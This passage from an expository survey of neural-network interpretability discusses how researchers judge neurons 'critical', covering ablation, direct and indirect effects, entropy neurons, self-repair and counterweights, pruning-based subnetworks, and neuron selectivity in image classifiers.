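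Masking gives better evidence than steering that the unsteered model relies on the selected group. However, Zhu and colleagues don't describe the control as matched for activation frequency. If they drew the random neurons from the whole model, about three quarters would lie outside the most active quarter, and masking a rarely active neuron usually changes little. Part of the 28.6-point difference could therefore come from how often the selected neurons are active rather than from their link to correctness. Drawing the random neurons from the same quarter as the selected ones would settle this.

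The groups are also large enough that masking as many neurons at random impairs the model. Masking a random 5% lowered the score by 20 points. A test on text that needs no reasoning would help show whether the selected neurons matter specifically for reasoning or for producing text in general.

### When does information count as representation?

Researchers often describe informative neurons as part of a network's representation of a property. In machine learning, "representation" can mean any list of intermediate activations, and in that sense every neuron in a layer belongs to one. Philosophers of cognitive science usually use the word for something that helps explain behaviour. For Nicholas Shea, a representation has a relation to the world, such as a correlation, that a system can exploit, and it takes part in internal processes that serve a task.

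Harding turns ideas of this kind into three criteria for a pattern of activations in a language model to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful probe is enough for the first criterion, but the other two require interventions.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, the researcher changes the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions. The test shows use only if the output then gets worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it used information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information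 should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% would not show that the model had used the information.

Researchers test for misrepresentation by examining a model's mistakes. In Harding's invented example, a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. It may have mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing the activations until probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

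The steering experiment of Dong and colleagues resembles this test but runs in the opposite direction. Harding's intervention moves the activations towards the truth, whereas steering starts when the model is likely to fail and pushes the neurons towards the level associated with success. If the neurons represented "this reasoning is correct", steering would give the model a false reading, and there is no obvious reason why that should improve the reasoning. The improvement makes more sense if the neurons promote something that helps, such as checking a result, though the experiment doesn't identify what that is.

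Not everyone accepts the third criterion, misrepresentation. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a property, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He leaves out misrepresentation because accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure. A map of Toronto that is accurate only about the highways still works for a driver who stays on them, while a driver who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost.

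A neuron that merely carries information can arguably count as part of a representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that ties representation to carrying information, as smoke does about fire and a thermometer does about temperature. A thermometer indicates the temperature even when nobody looks at it. A neuron that seems unused may matter in another task, or may be one of many that later layers use together. Harding assigns content to the whole pattern of activations, so a neuron could belong to that pattern even if removing it alone makes no difference.

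The main argument against this criterion is that information is too common. Yetman's map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody would say that the map represents the ink. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a network's activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Such leftovers can't explain anything the network does. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise considers it a general problem that probing relies on what information is present instead of how the network uses it.

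The argument against calling a neuron critical because it carries information about a property is stronger, since the best points in favor concern neurons that the network does use, but only together with other neurons or in a different task. Those points justify testing groups of neurons on several tasks before concluding that the network doesn't use the information. Such tests wouldn't change the conclusion for neuron A in the four-neuron network, because nothing in the network uses its activation.

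## Critical as a step in a circuit: direct effects, indirect effects and compensation

To show that a neuron performs a step in a circuit, a researcher has to find the paths by which the neuron affects the output, and an ordinary ablation lumps all the paths together. Take a neuron N that affects the output both by itself and through a later neuron L:

N → output

N → L → output

Let n and l be their activations in the intact network. Ablation changes N's activation to n′, and L responds by changing to l′. If y(n, l) is the output, then

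total effect = y(n′, l′) − y(n, l)

direct effect = y(n′, l) − y(n, l)

indirect effect = y(n, l′) − y(n, l)

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies these definitions to language models, with L standing for everything that N could influence. An ordinary ablation of N measures the total effect, while ablating N and holding L at its intact value measures the direct effect. For neuron B in the four-neuron network, the direct effect is −2, the indirect effect is +1.8 and the total effect is −0.2. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because that network's output is a simple sum, but they may not if L's influence on the output depends on N.

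### Reading a direct effect from the output weights

In a transformer, researchers can calculate direct effects without running the network again. Projecting what a neuron adds to the residual stream onto the answer's direction in the output matrix gives the neuron's contribution to the answer's logit. This calculation is called direct logit attribution:

direct contribution = a × (w · u) ÷ s

Here a is the neuron's activation, w is its output weights, u is the answer's column in the output matrix, and s is the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. If a is 2, w · u is 0.6 and s is 1.5, the neuron adds 0.8 to the logit. To study a choice between two answers, the researcher replaces u with the difference between their columns, so a neuron that raises both logits equally scores zero.

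A neuron can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect. This can happen when its output weights are nearly perpendicular to u but later neurons respond to what it writes. It can also happen when the neuron is active at an earlier token, because the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. A neuron active at "Colosseum" in "The Colosseum is in" can affect the answer only if an attention head carries its signal forward. McGrath and colleagues found large total effects and almost no direct effects in the early layers of Chinchilla 7B.

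Studies don't always use "direct effect" in this sense. In *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call their score a direct effect obtained by projection, but their formula is activation times gradient, which estimates the total effect. They applied it to GPT-2-XL, using sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because", where people expect "he", and "Gary feared Anna because", where they expect "she". The model preferred the expected word by 0.60 logits on average. Zeroing the 50 top-scoring neurons reduced this to 0.04, while zeroing 50 random ones reduced it to 0.57. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter to the output, but it doesn't show whether they affect it directly or through other neurons.

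### Entropy neurons

Direct logit attribution usually holds s at its intact value, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing s. Suppose the residual stream has three entries, 3, 4 and 0. The normalisation divides them by the vector's length, which is 5, and the output matrix multiplies the first two by 10 and ignores the third. The logits are 6 and 8, so the second answer has a probability of 0.88. Now a neuron adds 12 to the third entry. The length becomes 13 and the logits shrink to about 2.3 and 3.1. The second answer is still more likely, but its probability falls to 0.68. Direct logit attribution gives this neuron a score of zero for both answers.

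In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons of this kind in the last MLP block of several models, from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA2 7B. They are called entropy neurons because they change how widely the model spreads its probabilities. Their output weights are unusually large but barely affect the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions.

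To test the path, Stolfo and colleagues held each neuron at its mean and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens, once with s free to respond and once with s fixed. Fixing s made no significant difference for 100 random neurons but a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating the entropy neurons changed the model's confidence but rarely its top prediction.

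Whether this path counts as indirect depends partly on convention. Stolfo and colleagues treat the normalisation as a separate step between the neuron and the output, but a researcher who treats it as part of the output function would call the whole effect direct.

### How researchers measure compensation

Compensation, or self-repair, occurs when later parts of the network make up for some of what an ablation removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

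compensation = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct contribution

In their example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The compensation is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the net effect of all the downstream changes the ablation causes. If removing the head also deprives later layers of useful information, and this lowers the logit by another 0.3, the other changes must have raised it by 0.6.

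McGrath and colleagues had made the first broad measurements a year earlier, using 1,209 prompts that ask Chinchilla 7B for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of each attention and MLP layer at the last token, one layer at a time, with its output on other prompts. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

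They named the phenomenon after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They also found that some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, lowered it less when they ablated an attention layer that promoted the token. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all the compensation came from the MLP layers.

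Chinchilla 7B developed backups even though its developers trained it without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation for backups, though earlier researchers had suspected it was the cause.

Rushing and Nanda then ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Compensation appeared in several families of models but was incomplete on average and very uneven. For the same head, it could be negligible at one token and exceed the head's whole contribution at the next.

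Part of the compensation came from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. For one head in Pythia-160M, this happened on about 91% of the tested tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's activations with ones from other text, and on all of them when they used zeros instead. Across models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they regard this figure as a rough guide.

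Another part of the self-repair came from a few neurons in later MLP layers. In Llama-7B, the single most responsive neuron in the last MLP layer often made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's contribution. Many of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. Which neurons responded most also varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clean explanation.

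### Backups and counterweights

A neuron that takes over after an ablation and a neuron that merely stops resisting can produce identical measurements. Suppose neuron P adds 1 to a logit, and removing P lowers the logit by 0.3:

| | P, intact | Later neuron, intact | Later neuron, P removed | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Opposition | 1 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |

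Compensation is 0.7 in both rows. In the backup case, P supplied a full point in the intact network, and the ablation effect understates this. In the opposition case, the later neuron was already cancelling most of P's contribution before the ablation and nothing repaired the network afterwards, so 0.3 accurately measures P's net contribution.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair is mostly opposition of this kind. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, and they used the pairs that each model judged correctly, which numbered 478 to 598 depending on the model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the correct verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

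In each model, they found one or two hidden MLP units, which they call the core, that account for much of the verdict. Replacing these units' activations with those from the opposite statement removed more than half of the margin.

They then varied the core's activation in steps. Let a be its activation on the current statement, and m the midpoint between a and its activation on the opposite statement. Setting the activation to v gives a dose of

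λ = (v − m) ÷ (a − m)

At λ = 1 the core is intact, at λ = 0 its activation is the same for both statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. Every ablation of the core also sets a value of λ, but the researcher hasn't chosen it. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint m is 3. Setting the activation to zero then gives λ = −1.5 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and λ = 1.5 on the false statement, which exaggerates it. Mean ablation gives a λ close to 0 on average, but the absolute value of λ reached 5.1 on some pairs where the core's two activations were nearly equal. Some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda saw could come from differences in λ.

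At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of later units. They swapped a unit's activation for the one it has on the opposite statement, with the core dosed there in the same way, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive result means that the unit supports the correct verdict, and a negative one that it opposes it. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, most results lay close to a straight line:

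contribution = own + γ × λ

The constant "own" is the part of the unit's effect on the margin that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the unit's link to the core. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay. If own is 0 and γ is −1, the unit lowers the margin by 1 in the intact model and has no effect at λ = 0, so removing the core's signal appears to trigger a repair that adds 1 to the margin.

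The table gives the core's share of the verdict margin in each model and the contribution of one prominent counterweight. The values in the last column are far outside the range of natural activations.

| Model | Core units | Core's share of margin | Counterweight, intact | Counterweight at λ = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | −0.10 | +0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | −2.1 | +3.9 |
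| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | −5.7 | +8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | −1.5 | +3.2 |

All four neurons oppose the correct verdict while the core supports it, and support it once the core strongly opposes it. Their importance differs greatly between models. At λ = −1, the Gemma neuron made up for 17% of the margin lost on true statements and 25% on false ones, while the Llama neuron made up for very little.

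Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues considered only units whose output weights strongly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". They fitted each line to the results at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then checked it at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range.

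They found the same responses in the versions of the models from before instruction training. They also found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes in three prominent counterweights. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because swapping in the opposite signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a component does.

### Does a negative slope prove opposition?

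A straight line with a negative slope is weaker evidence for opposition than a negative contribution in the intact model, which all four neurons in the table have. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 at λ = 0, exactly as a backup would. Even neuron C of the four-neuron network, which is silent until B falls, would come close to such a line, with contributions of 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.8 as B's dose goes from 1 to −1 in steps of ½. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some units may become active only after an ablation, and their results don't rule this out.

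Attention heads in GPT-2 Small seem to include both types. In sentences like the earlier example, where John gives a drink to Mary, the model finds the right name partly through "name mover" heads, which copy it to the output. Earlier researchers had found eight "backup" heads that seemed to take over when the name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of two name movers and tested ten later heads from the published circuit. Seven responded linearly, all with a negative γ, and five of those were supposed backups. The strongest of the seven by far was a head already known for suppressing copied words.

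Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured some of the same heads with and without the name movers. One supposed backup head had an effect of −0.36 on the preference for the right name in the intact model and +0.24 after the name movers were removed, as the opposition account predicts. Another head's effect was already slightly positive and rose from +0.05 to +0.31. Both heads have a negative γ in the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, so the slope alone doesn't distinguish them.

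There is also evidence that layers oppose each other in models that have not been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly against the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Unrelated vectors with this many dimensions would almost never be that far from perpendicular. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The finding makes widespread counterweights more plausible but doesn't identify any, because it concerns whole layers, and a layer may reverse something that has little to do with the answer.

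### What a small ablation effect can mean

If removing a neuron has only a small effect, the neuron may do little, a backup may replace it, or a counterweight may have been offsetting it. The neuron's direct contribution helps distinguish these explanations. If it is also small, other components have little direct contribution to compensate for, although the neuron may still feed later components that have backups of their own. If it is large, the researcher can look for later components whose contributions changed when the neuron was removed, and check what they were doing in the intact network.

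Removing the suspected backups as well shows how much they compensate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three name movers from GPT-2 Small, which changed the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also prove that, in the intact model, a completely silent backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. They therefore rank each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the name movers are gone. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking based on the intact model.

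In a further test, they removed the name movers and froze the heads found by this ranking at their intact outputs. The preference for the right name then dropped sharply, so these heads compensate for the loss. However, freezing a counterweight would have the same result, because it would keep opposing a signal that no longer exists. The test shows which heads compensate, but their contributions in the intact network are still needed to tell what kind of compensation it is.

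Comparing noising with denoising can also reveal a hidden contribution. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted one name mover head in an otherwise clean run, the effect was only 0.29, which ranked twelfth among the model's 144 heads. When they restored the same head in a corrupted run, the effect was 2.58, the largest of any head. They call the difference an interaction effect because it reflects how much the head's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model.

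### Is a circuit role independent of the output?

Researchers usually find circuits by measuring the output, so the choice of measure affects which components they include. Circuit-based definitions therefore share some of the problems of output-based ones, even though they concern what a neuron does and not how much damage its removal causes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of several models by noising and by denoising. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed by a single word, such as a singular noun changed to a plural, the correlation between the rankings could reach 0.996. With less similar prompts, it fell as low as 0.10. In GPT-2 Small, noising placed all nine heads that help to detect the repeated name among the top 26, while denoising placed only one of them there. These heads pass their results to later heads, so restoring one alone has little effect if the rest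 of the chain is still processing a prompt without a repeated name.

A neuron can therefore have a role in a circuit even if removing it has little or no total effect on the output, because a backup may then perform its step. But if no change to the neuron could affect the output under any condition, the neuron is not a step in producing it.

A circuit-based claim adds an account of the path and the function, and output measures alone often get the function wrong. "Interpretability in the Wild", which first described GPT-2 Small's backup heads, selected eight because their direct effects passed a 2% threshold after the name movers were removed. Only four of the eight behaved like name movers.

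Output weights can also be misleading. The prominent Gemma counterweight raises the logits of "wrong" and similar words, so judging by its weights, it appears to detect false statements. But its activity reduces the margin for the correct verdict on both true and false statements. If it acts mainly through those words, it must be more active on true statements than on false ones, which means it opposes the verdict "true" rather than detecting falsehood.

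To support a claim about a neuron's function, a researcher needs to change one feature of the input at a time to show what the neuron responds to, and block its connection to each later component to show which ones use its signal. The proposed function should also predict something the researcher didn't use to find the neuron. Entropy neurons meet much of this standard. Fixing s blocks their main path. If they regulate confidence, ablating them should change the model's certainty more than its choice of word, as it did in LLaMA2 7B. Lowering confidence should also help when the model is wrong and hurt when it is right, and Stolfo and colleagues found this as well. They then studied repetitive passages, where a model can become very sure of the next word. The entropy neurons reduced the model's confidence there, which limits the loss if the repetition breaks off.

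## Critical as part of a small subnetwork that keeps the output

An ordinary ablation switches off a few neurons and leaves the rest running. A researcher can also do the reverse, switching off all but a small set and checking whether the network still gives the same output. Under this version of the output-based definition, a neuron is critical if it belongs to the smallest set that keeps the output.

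Researchers usually look for such a set with a pruning objective. Let a be the activations of all N neurons on an input x, and let m be a list of N zeros and ones, with a one for each neuron to keep. The objective is to choose the m that minimises

difference between f(x) and f(x; m × a), with at most κ ones in m

where f(x) is the intact output and f(x; m × a) is the output when m multiplies the activations entry by entry. The smallest set corresponds to the lowest κ at which the difference stays within a chosen tolerance. There are 2^N possible lists, far too many to try, so every method relies on some kind of search. The objective compares only outputs. It doesn't depend on what the kept neurons did in the intact network.

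### Critical paths in image classifiers

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a "critical path" for each of ten classes in VGG-16, a standard image classifier. They scored the feature maps in the last six convolutional layers by activation and gradient, kept the top 10% for a class and deleted the others. The reduced network only had to accept or reject pictures as members of that class. On average, it accepted 98.6% of pictures from the class and 11.0% of pictures from other classes. Given 100 pictures from each class, it would accept about 99 from its own class and 99 from the other nine, so the path keeps much less than the original output.

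Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), searched for a separate subnetwork for every image. Their method, distillation-guided routing, multiplies each feature map by an adjustable gate. All gates start at 1, which leaves the network unchanged. Over 30 steps, gradient descent then lowers

(cross-entropy between the original and new predictions) + 0.05 × (sum of the gates)

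The second term pushes gates towards zero. The method keeps the set of gates from the step with the lowest total, considering only steps where the top prediction still matches the original. In VGG-16, this left about 13.5% of the feature maps open. Gates can rise above 1, so the subnetwork may amplify the feature maps that remain.

Wang and colleagues define critical feature maps as those whose removal badly damages performance, but they select maps that are sufficient to keep the prediction. To link the selection to the definition, they switched off the 1% of each image's critical maps with the largest gates and left the rest of the network intact. Accuracy fell by 33.84 points. This shows that the maps with the largest gates matter in the intact network, but it gives little evidence about the others. A map that was inactive on the image could be among those selected without affecting the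 result, because switching it off changes nothing.

### How pruning can select silent neurons

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) showed that pruning selects such neurons. If a search deletes an active neuron that was keeping another one at zero, the second neuron becomes active, as C does in the four-neuron network once B is gone. The subnetwork may then keep the right answer through a path that the intact network never used.

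Khakzar and colleagues consider such a subnetwork undesirable. They argue that in a ReLU network, a positive activation indicates that some feature is present in the input, while zero indicates that it is absent. They also prove that a neuron that outputs zero has a Shapley value of zero. The Shapley value averages the effect of removing a neuron over all combinations of the other neurons in its layer. Since the neuron already outputs zero, setting it to zero has no effect in any combination. The proof covers only one layer at a time. Deleting neurons in earlier layers can make the neuron active, and removing it may then have an effect.

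To show how far pruning can go wrong, they designed a deliberately bad greedy algorithm:

1. Start with every neuron in the network.
2. Score each neuron by the size of its activation times its gradient.
3. Delete the neurons with the lowest scores, but spare any neuron whose activation is zero.
4. Recalculate all the scores in the reduced network and delete again, until only κ neurons remain.

Ordinary greedy pruning would delete the silent neurons first, because they score zero. Step 3 spares them, so they stay in the network while active neurons are deleted, and some of the silent neurons become active and start to contribute. The output stays close to the original because each round deletes the active neurons with the smallest estimated effect.

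Khakzar and colleagues ran several methods on VGG-16 with 1,000 photographs, selecting a tenth of the neurons each time. About 69% of the neurons that the greedy algorithm selected had been silent in the intact network, compared with about 8% for distillation-guided routing that started with all gates open. Routing selected a larger share of originally silent neurons when the gates started at random values between 0 and 1. One likely reason is that random gates immediately weaken most activations, so the search begins in a network where some of these neurons are already active. On their conference poster, Khakzar and colleagues add that different pruning methods select paths that do not overlap, and conclude that many paths satisfy the objective.

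They also checked what the selected neurons respond to. They froze the weights, ran only the selected neurons, and adjusted an artificial image until it produced the strongest possible response. For a photograph of figs, running the full network produced an image with features typical of the class "fig". Running only the neurons that had been active on the photograph produced an image similar to the photograph. Running only the 2% of neurons with the largest contributions in the intact network produced an image of just the figs. The neurons selected by pruning produced images resembling noise, except for those selected by routing from open gates.

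A similar check compared the top neuron each method selected in the last convolutional layer for a photograph of a bird. Ranking by contribution selected a neuron for the bird's eye, and routing from open gates selected one related to feathers. The other pruning methods selected neurons with no visible connection to the picture. Both checks depend on people judging a few images, but their results agree with the counts of silent neurons.

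### Ranking neurons in the intact network

As a remedy, Khakzar and colleagues propose ranking neurons by their contribution in the intact network and keeping the highest-ranked ones. They estimate contributions with activation times gradient or with integrated gradients, both of which give an inactive neuron a score of zero.

The remedy is still an output-based method and, like the bad algorithm, scores neurons by activation times gradient. But the bad algorithm recalculated the scores after each round of deletions, as the network grew less like the original, while the remedy calculates them once, before any deletions. The fault therefore lay in using an altered network to compare neurons, not in judging them by their effect on the output.

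Pruning can select silent neurons even when the algorithm isn't designed to do so. Wang and colleagues designed distillation-guided routing to find meaningful paths, and it still selected some silent neurons, though their share was small, at 8%. Khakzar and colleagues accept that the method finds roughly the critical neurons when it starts from open gates, which explains why Wang and colleagues saw meaningful paths. Selecting silent neurons is a much more serious problem for methods that depart further from the intact network. Researchers can measure how serious it is by recording which of the selected neurons were active before pruning. If the goal is only a smaller network, it doesn't matter that a useful neuron was silent before pruning.

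Ranking by contribution also has a drawback, because it doesn't guarantee that the top neurons can keep the output by themselves. When Khakzar and colleagues use their selected neurons to explain a prediction, they hold all the other neurons at their original activations instead of setting them to zero. The output on that image is then the same whichever neurons they selected, so this step can't test whether the set is sufficient. It does provide a stable gradient through the selected neurons, which they use to find the pixels that matter.

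They tested those pixels by deleting them from the images and retraining a classifier. If the pixels were important, the new classifier should do badly. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, its score across different amounts of deletion was 0.574 after using integrated gradients on neurons to choose the pixels, and 0.741 after using integrated gradients on pixels. This supports the ranking of neurons only indirectly, because the retrained classifier is a different network and may rely on different features.

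### Subnetworks for grammar in language models

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small subnetworks in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They treat hidden MLP units as neurons and count the same unit at two token positions as two neurons.

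They scored each neuron with a variant of attribution patching, using the singular and plural versions of a sentence. To make the gradient less noisy, they calculated it as if the attention weights, the normalisation and the non-linear part of each MLP were fixed at their values for the current input. They averaged the scores over 300 pairs of sentences and kept the k highest-scoring neurons. They then tested these neurons in the original model on 40 new pairs, with all other MLP neurons set to their mean activations.

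Let m(S) be the average logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong verb when only the neurons in S run normally. Then

faithfulness of S = (m(S) − m(none)) ÷ (m(all) − m(none))

Suppose the right verb's logit exceeds the wrong verb's by 4 in the intact model, by 0.5 when every neuron is set to its mean, and by 3.65 when only the subnetwork is left running. The faithfulness is then (3.65 − 0.5) ÷ (4 − 0.5), or 0.9. Arora and colleagues also measured completeness, which uses the same formula but ablates the subnetwork and leaves the other neurons running. A perfect subnetwork has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

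About 200 neurons, out of the model's 458,752 hidden MLP units per token, came close to perfect on both measures. Using the outputs of the MLP blocks instead of their hidden units required sets about 100 times larger. In a version of the experiment that scored neurons from single sentences, hidden units also gave the smallest subnetworks when the switched-off neurons were set to zero instead of to their means.

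This procedure avoids the main fault of the greedy algorithm. Arora and colleagues choose neurons by their activity in the intact model and fix the activations of those they switch off, so these can't become active again. The completeness test lets other neurons respond, yet the preference for the right verb still almost disappeared, so no backup outside the set made up for much of the loss. But completeness can require a set to include neurons that the intact network doesn't use. If an inactive backup like neuron C can take over, only a set that includes it will score 0.

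Faithfulness is always relative to the parts that a researcher is prepared to switch off. Here the attention heads kept running, so the 200 neurons could not produce agreement alone. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, avoid faithfulness because it is hard to say what "everything else" is, especially when testing a single component. They instead copy the set's activations from the plural version of a sentence into the singular version, or the reverse, and measure

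sufficiency = (change in verb preference after copying) ÷ (change in verb preference when the subject itself changes)

A set that scores 1 controls the verb as fully as the subject does, while the rest of the model is still running. In Pythia-1B, just 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the verb.

Yao and colleagues also followed the model through its training. It already got 99.0% of the sentence pairs right after 2,000 of 143,000 steps, and it got 94.8% at the end. In between, the set of neurons it relied on shrank, and control of agreement moved from two attention heads to a third. Training alone, without any pruning, changed how the model produced its outputs, though the outputs at the two stages were similar.

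### Steering the steps of an answer

Arora and colleagues then studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the 257 neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. They picked 23 of these by hand, using a language model's descriptions of each neuron, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital".

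They tested the groups by steering, which here means multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups, all except "state", changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state.

They also steered one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their set, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The state is the result of the first step, so this suggests that the neuron helps with the second step, going from the state to its capital.

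A specific wrong answer is better evidence about a neuron's role than a general loss of accuracy. But Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by their descriptions and picked one multiplier for each group, so each label had a good chance of passing the test. Steering also leaves the rest of the model running, so it supports the claim that these small groups influence particular steps, but not that 23 or even 257 neurons could answer the question without the others.

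### When several subnetworks are enough

A smallest set can also leave out neurons that the intact network uses. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of their six "an" neurons while setting all other MLP neurons in the same layers to zero, except four that are almost always active. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move away from their original values.

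| Neurons kept, out of six | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| All except the strongest (layer 14) | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, a search for the smallest set would return the neurons in layers 14 and 5 and leave out the other four, even though those four help the model do without the strongest neuron. Shilov and colleagues describe the six as casting unequal but partly interchangeable votes for the same outcome. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

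The bottom row of the table is an essential control. If the model could make the same prediction without any of the MLP neurons in those layers, any subset would pass the test, including an empty one. Shilov and colleagues therefore also require that removing all those neurons changes the prediction. A single group of up to 128 neurons met all the conditions in at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, and across at least 12 layers together for 3.3%.

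The four neurons that stay on in every row include three of the 12 that Arora and colleagues excluded from their circuits because those 12 appeared for every task and at many token positions. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to find neurons specific to a task. But "six neurons are enough" then means that six are enough when the four others, the attention heads and all the other layers are also running.

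## Image classifiers: do the most selective neurons do the most work?

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to one class of picture and weakly to the others. Researchers often use these neurons to describe a network, assuming that a neuron which singles out dogs also helps the network to recognise dogs. This assumption links an information-based definition of a "critical" neuron to an output-based one. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind tested it by measuring both the selectivity of neurons and the damage from ablating them, and their results started a long dispute.

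### The original comparison

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied three kinds of network, which classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The neurons were hidden units in the digit network and whole feature maps in the other two. They calculated each neuron's class selectivity index, then set the neuron to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

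The ranking of neurons by selectivity did not match their ranking by how much damage removing them did. The correlation between the two rankings would be near 1 if they matched, but it was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing a selective feature map tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective maps also did no more damage than removing others.

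Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with mutual information, which also counts information spread over several classes. It was also a poor predictor of the damage in general, although they saw some relationship in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Earlier research on pruning had found that another measure, the sum of the absolute values of a feature map's weights, does predict the effect of removing the map. This sum was uncorrelated with selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated with it in the CIFAR-10 network.

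They suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network. Part of their evidence was that networks trained with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations, had less selective feature maps and kept more of their accuracy as the team removed maps. But batch normalisation changes much else about a network, so lower selectivity may not explain why these networks kept more accuracy.

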